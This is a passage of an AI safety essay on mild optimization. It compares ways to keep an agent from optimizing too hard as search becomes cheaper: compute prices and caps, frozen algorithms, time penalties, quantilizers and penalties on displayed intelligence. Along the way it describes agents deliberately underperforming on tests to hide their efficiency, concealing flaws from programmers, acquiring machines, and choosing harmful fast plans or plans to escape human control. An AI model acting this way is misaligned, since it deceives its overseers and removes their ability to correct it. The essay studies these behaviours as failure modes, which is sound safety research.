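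Under a fixed compute penalty, the agent stops being mild and ends up accepting only the best 2% of tickets, which adds 3.3 bits of optimization. A fixed cap on computation limits optimization even less. An agent that can use 5 units of computation without penalty draws 5 tickets and keeps the best, which is worth 0.83 on average. After the improvement, the same 5 units produce 500 tickets, and the best is worth 0.998 on average. This adds about 6.5 bits, twice as many as under the penalty, because the agent has no reason to leave any of its allowance unused.

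### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the training computation needed for a given capability falls. "Effective compute" is the actual computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, a fixed cap on computation allows 27 (3³) times as much effective compute after three years.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others, which MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls the canonical paper on the subject. The 2024 study used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text.

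Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale. They estimated that capability at a fixed amount of training computation rose by 0.297 points per year. Within a family of similar models, each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of computation added 0.168 points. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

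e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The plausible range is 1 to 50, mainly because the second number differs between model families. The central estimate rises to 9 for models with the best algorithms of their time.

MIRI's analysis, from the same month, puts the efficiency gain at 16-fold or 60-fold per year, depending on how it averages across capability levels. It measures "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less computation. This may be faster than progress at the frontier because later models can learn from the output of earlier ones. A commenter on the forum version objected that the method seemed unreliable, because the results for individual capability levels ranged from about 1-fold to over 19,000-fold per year. The commenter agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress, and offered a forecast that implied a gain of about 13-fold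 over the following year.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10 times per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The published estimates it collects range from 1.1 to 300. The table shows how some of these rates would affect a fixed limit if they continued.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain after three years | Time until a hundredfold gain | Share of tickets accepted after three years at a price of 0.02 |
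|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | 3 times | 27 times | 4.2 years | 3.8% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 216 times | 2.6 years | 1.4% |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1,000 times | 2 years | 0.6% |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20 times | 8,000 times | 1.5 years | 0.2% |
| MIRI, highest average | 60 times | 216,000 times | 1.1 years | 0.04% |

The last column is only illustrative, because these estimates are for training, and an agent's run-time search may improve at a different rate. The price of using a model is probably a better guide to run-time efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an estimate by Gundlach and others, based on the falling prices of open models, that efficiency improves about threefold per year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Even at that rate, a fixed limit would fail the hundredfold test in a little over four years.

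### Raising the price in step with efficiency

A designer who knows that efficiency has improved a hundredfold can cancel the improvement by raising the penalty from 0.02 to 2 per unit of computation, so that the penalty does not reward efficiency.

The estimates above are too uncertain for the designer to reliably offset efficiency gains by raising the price of compute. Suppose the designer relies on Epoch AI's best guess and raises the price 1,000-fold over three years. If efficiency actually improved by 50 times per year, each draw costs only 0.00016, and the agent accepts only the best 1.8% of tickets. If it improved by 2 times per year, each draw costs 2.50, which is more than any ticket is worth, so the agent does nothing.

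Efficiency gains can also depend on scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older kind of network, at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If run-time search behaves similarly, a penalty based on the average gain would be too high for small systems and too low for large ones.

The designer could instead test the agent itself on standard problems and record how much computation it uses. But an agent that understands the purpose of the test has a reason to waste computation during it. In the ticket model, an agent that hides a hundredfold improvement keeps 0.98 per task, compared with 0.80 if the designer discovers the improvement and raises the price. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar incentive for a system that knows its programmers would repair a flaw in its objective. The system has a reason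 to conceal the flaw, because the repaired system would no longer pursue the present objective. Inspectors might notice crude waste, such as calculations whose results the agent never uses, but a deliberately poor search strategy would be harder to recognize.

Penalizing the agent for each plan it compares would avoid the need to measure computation, since the penalty would be 0.02 per plan regardless of how much computation it took. However, this would encourage the agent to use methods such as guided search, which can find extreme plans without comparing many alternatives.

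### Freezing the algorithm

If the agent's algorithm cannot change, each draw takes the same number of operations, so a penalty or cap on operations continues to limit the number of draws. The limit must be set in operations rather than seconds, because a processor 100 times faster would let the same algorithm make 100 times as many draws per second.

Taylor and colleagues hope that mild optimization could become much easier if designers could build systems that do not try to modify themselves or outsource computation to the physical world. Designers might then be able to tune a system's capabilities until it could achieve only good-enough results, without worrying that it would acquire more resources and start maximizing.

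This hope depends on another unsolved problem in the same agenda, how to remove an agent's incentives to gain resources and improve itself. The methods that Taylor and colleagues review have major shortcomings. Several try to let people switch an agent's objective without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent the switch. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a successful version might generalize to an agent with no incentive to change how much computation it has.

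The ban on outside help would also have to be strict. According to LessWrong, an agent that accepts good-enough plans can be relied on to stay mild only if it does all its thinking locally, using fixed and known algorithms that do not maximize, and builds nothing in its environment that computes more than a pocket calculator. Even a thermostat is a borderline case, because it keeps pushing part of the world toward a chosen temperature.

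Few useful systems would meet this standard. A language model with frozen parameters can still write a search program and run it, so the designer would have to freeze its tools too. The owner would also have a growing incentive to lift the freeze. If search algorithms improved sixfold per year, after three years the frozen one would need 216 times as much computation as the best available.

### Charging for physical time

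In 2019, Linda Linsefors proposed charging an agent for the time a task takes, in a post that LessWrong lists under mild optimization. The agent maximizes

U(T) − λT,

where T is the time since the start, U(T) is the utility of the state of the world at that time, and λ is the price per unit of time. The agent chooses T. Because U has an upper limit, the benefit of continuing eventually falls below the price. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the price is 0.01 per hour, the agent will never continue for more than 100 hours. Linsefors preferred this to a fixed deadline because designers don't know in advance when further work will stop being worthwhile.

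The main advantage of penalizing time is that the penalty covers delegation. If the agent hands work to another machine, the time until that work is finished still counts. The penalty also applies to both finding a plan and carrying it out, which leaves fewer loopholes than a penalty on computation alone.

A penalty on time still rewards efficiency. Suppose each draw takes one minute and the designer sets a penalty of 0.02 per minute. An algorithm that is 100 times faster lowers the penalty per draw to 0.0002, so the agent becomes as selective as it would under a compute penalty. The agent can also run 100 machines at once, which gives it the best of 100 draws, worth 0.99 on average, for a penalty of only 0.02. A compute penalty would count all 100 draws, so a time penalty gives the agent a stronger reason to acquire more machines.

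Commenters on the proposal raised two objections that apply even if search does not improve. The first was that the agent still picks the best combination of plan and finishing time, which puts just as much optimization pressure on the choice. The second was that the fastest plan may be harmful. If an agent has to produce a widget, ordering the parts normally might take a few weeks, while taking control of nuclear weapons and threatening the world might get the factory to work nonstop. Toxic self-replicating machines might be faster still, and the agent has no reason to care what they do after the widget exists.

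Raising the penalty makes speed more valuable, until the penalty is so high that the agent does nothing. Time pressure could also have benefits. One commenter suggested that if people judge the result, an agent that is short of time may find it easier to be honest than to deceive them.

Linsefors also worried about what happens after T. An agent that isn't sure whether T has passed will act as if it hasn't, because its actions matter only in that case. As it becomes less likely that T is still ahead, the agent's behavior may become increasingly strange. She considered adding a reward for being switched off at T, but found no good objective definition of "switched off" that would cover any other agents the agent had created.

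In some environments, thinking for longer is a disadvantage even if the designer doesn't penalize it. *Finding the Time to Think*, a recent preprint, describes an agent that can either react immediately or plan for several steps. While it plans, a simpler reflex policy continues to act, so the agent has to weigh the benefit of a better decision later against the harm from worse actions in the meantime. This discourages long planning when the situation changes quickly, but a faster planner would let the agent think further ahead in the same time.

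### Limiting selectivity directly

A quantilizer limits how selective the agent can be, regardless of how heavily computation is penalized. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The announcement contrasts a quantilizer with an agent that maximizes its stock market profits without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to every available action, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of the actions within that fraction.

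In the ticket model, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 picks at random from the tickets worth more than 0.80. More efficient computation helps it locate that threshold more accurately but does not raise the threshold. The quantilizer therefore applies about 2.3 bits of selection even when computation carries no penalty.

It may still pick the very best ticket by chance, but not much more often than the base distribution would. The best fraction has a total base probability of q, so scaling this up to 1 multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q. All other actions get a probability of zero. For any action,

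probability under the quantilizer ≤ base probability / q.

If 0.1% of candidate plans are plans for escaping human control, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 20% of candidates (q = 0.2) will pick one of them at most 0.5% of the time. This limit stays the same if search comes to need 100 times less compute, but an agent with a fixed penalty per unit of compute would then pick one 5% of the time.

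The same reasoning applies to unknown harms. If actions drawn from the base distribution cause 1 unit of harm on average, the quantilizer's actions cause at most 5 on average, even if the most harmful actions are also the ones it ranks highest. Taylor and colleagues note that quantilizing is the best strategy if the unknown harms are arranged in the worst possible way that keeps their average low under the base distribution.

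The limit also applies to a quantilizer's attempts to become a maximizer, which LessWrong describes as the key advance over satisficing. If becoming a maximizer has a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 chooses it with a probability of at most five in a million, however much expected utility it offers.

However, this protection applies to each choice separately. If the agent makes ten choices with q = 0.2, a particular sequence of actions can become 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, times as likely as under the base distribution, which is 23 bits of selection. An agent that thinks 100 times faster might also make 100 times as many choices, so the designer would need to quantilize over whole plans or limit the total bits of selection per task.

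### Finding a safe and useful base distribution

The main difficulty, according to Taylor and colleagues, is finding a base distribution where a random action from the top 1% would probably accomplish the task and a random action from the whole distribution would still be safe. Random movements of a robot arm might be fairly safe, but hardly any would paint a car. A distribution based on what people do would contain more useful actions, but also some dangerous ones.

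The two requirements conflict more as tasks get harder. If only one in a million human plans would solve a problem, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to have a good chance of solving it. That q could make any harmful plan a million times as likely as it is among human plans. If one human plan in ten million is catastrophic, the chance of choosing a catastrophic plan could be as high as 10%. If one in 100,000 is catastrophic, the calculated limit exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

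Long-term goals pose a related problem, described on LessWrong. If good long-run outcomes are very unlikely by default, a quantilizer would probably choose policies that don't achieve them, because achieving them would require too much selection.

The bits also measure only the selection the quantilizer adds. If the base distribution consists of plans from another AI system that has already optimized hard, the result is not mild, even though the quantilizer adds only 2.3 bits. A designer who updated the base distribution with each new generation of AI systems would gradually lose the protection, even with q fixed.

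### Penalizing displayed intelligence

Taylor and colleagues suggest a penalty on high intelligence that is meant to still let a system reach its goal quickly and waste few resources. Whether that is possible depends on how intelligence is measured.

If the metric is bits per unit of computation, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 definition, the penalty encourages waste. An agent that gets 2.3 bits from 5 units of computation scores 0.46 bits per unit. It can lower this to 0.0046 by using another 495 units on pointless calculations, while achieving the same result. The penalty would discourage the economical behavior that Taylor and colleagues want.

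Counting only the bits of the result avoids this. In the ticket model, suppose the agent loses m units of utility for each bit of selection. If computation is free, the share of tickets it should accept is

2m / ln 2.

With a penalty of 0.07 per bit, the agent accepts the best 20%. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.02 per unit of computation, the agent accepts about the best third before the hundredfold improvement and the best 20% afterward. The agent still has a reason to save computation, but the penalty per bit prevents any further improvement from making it more selective.

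This version passes the test, but it needs a base distribution to count the bits, so it shares the quantilizer's main difficulty. Taylor and colleagues mention two existing metrics of something like optimization capability. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence averages an agent's performance across many environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Neither directly measures how hard a system is optimizing for a particular task. A system might also lower its universal intelligence score by performing badly in unrelated environments.

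They also propose games similar to Atari's, with deliberate glitches that a clever sequence of actions can exploit, to find out which systems can score well without using the glitches. Researchers could use these games to test these designs by giving each one 100 times as much search and measuring whether it exploited the glitches more often.

| Design | What the designer limits | Does the agent stay mild after search becomes 100 times cheaper? | Main weakness |
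|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute price | Computation, through a penalty | No | Each efficiency gain weakens the limit |
| Fixed compute cap | Total computation | No | The agent uses its whole allowance |
| Price that rises with efficiency | Effective computation | Yes, if the designer measures efficiency correctly | The agent has a reason to hide its efficiency |
| Frozen algorithm | Changes to the algorithm and the operations it uses | Yes, without self-modification or outside help | Nobody knows how to rule these out reliably |
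| Time penalty | Time until the task is finished | No | It favors fast plans, including harmful ones |
| Quantilizer | Selectivity of each choice | Yes, if the number of choices stays fixed | It needs a base distribution that is both safe and useful |
| Penalty on displayed intelligence | Whatever the metric counts | Yes, if the metric counts the bits of the result | No suitable metric exists yet |
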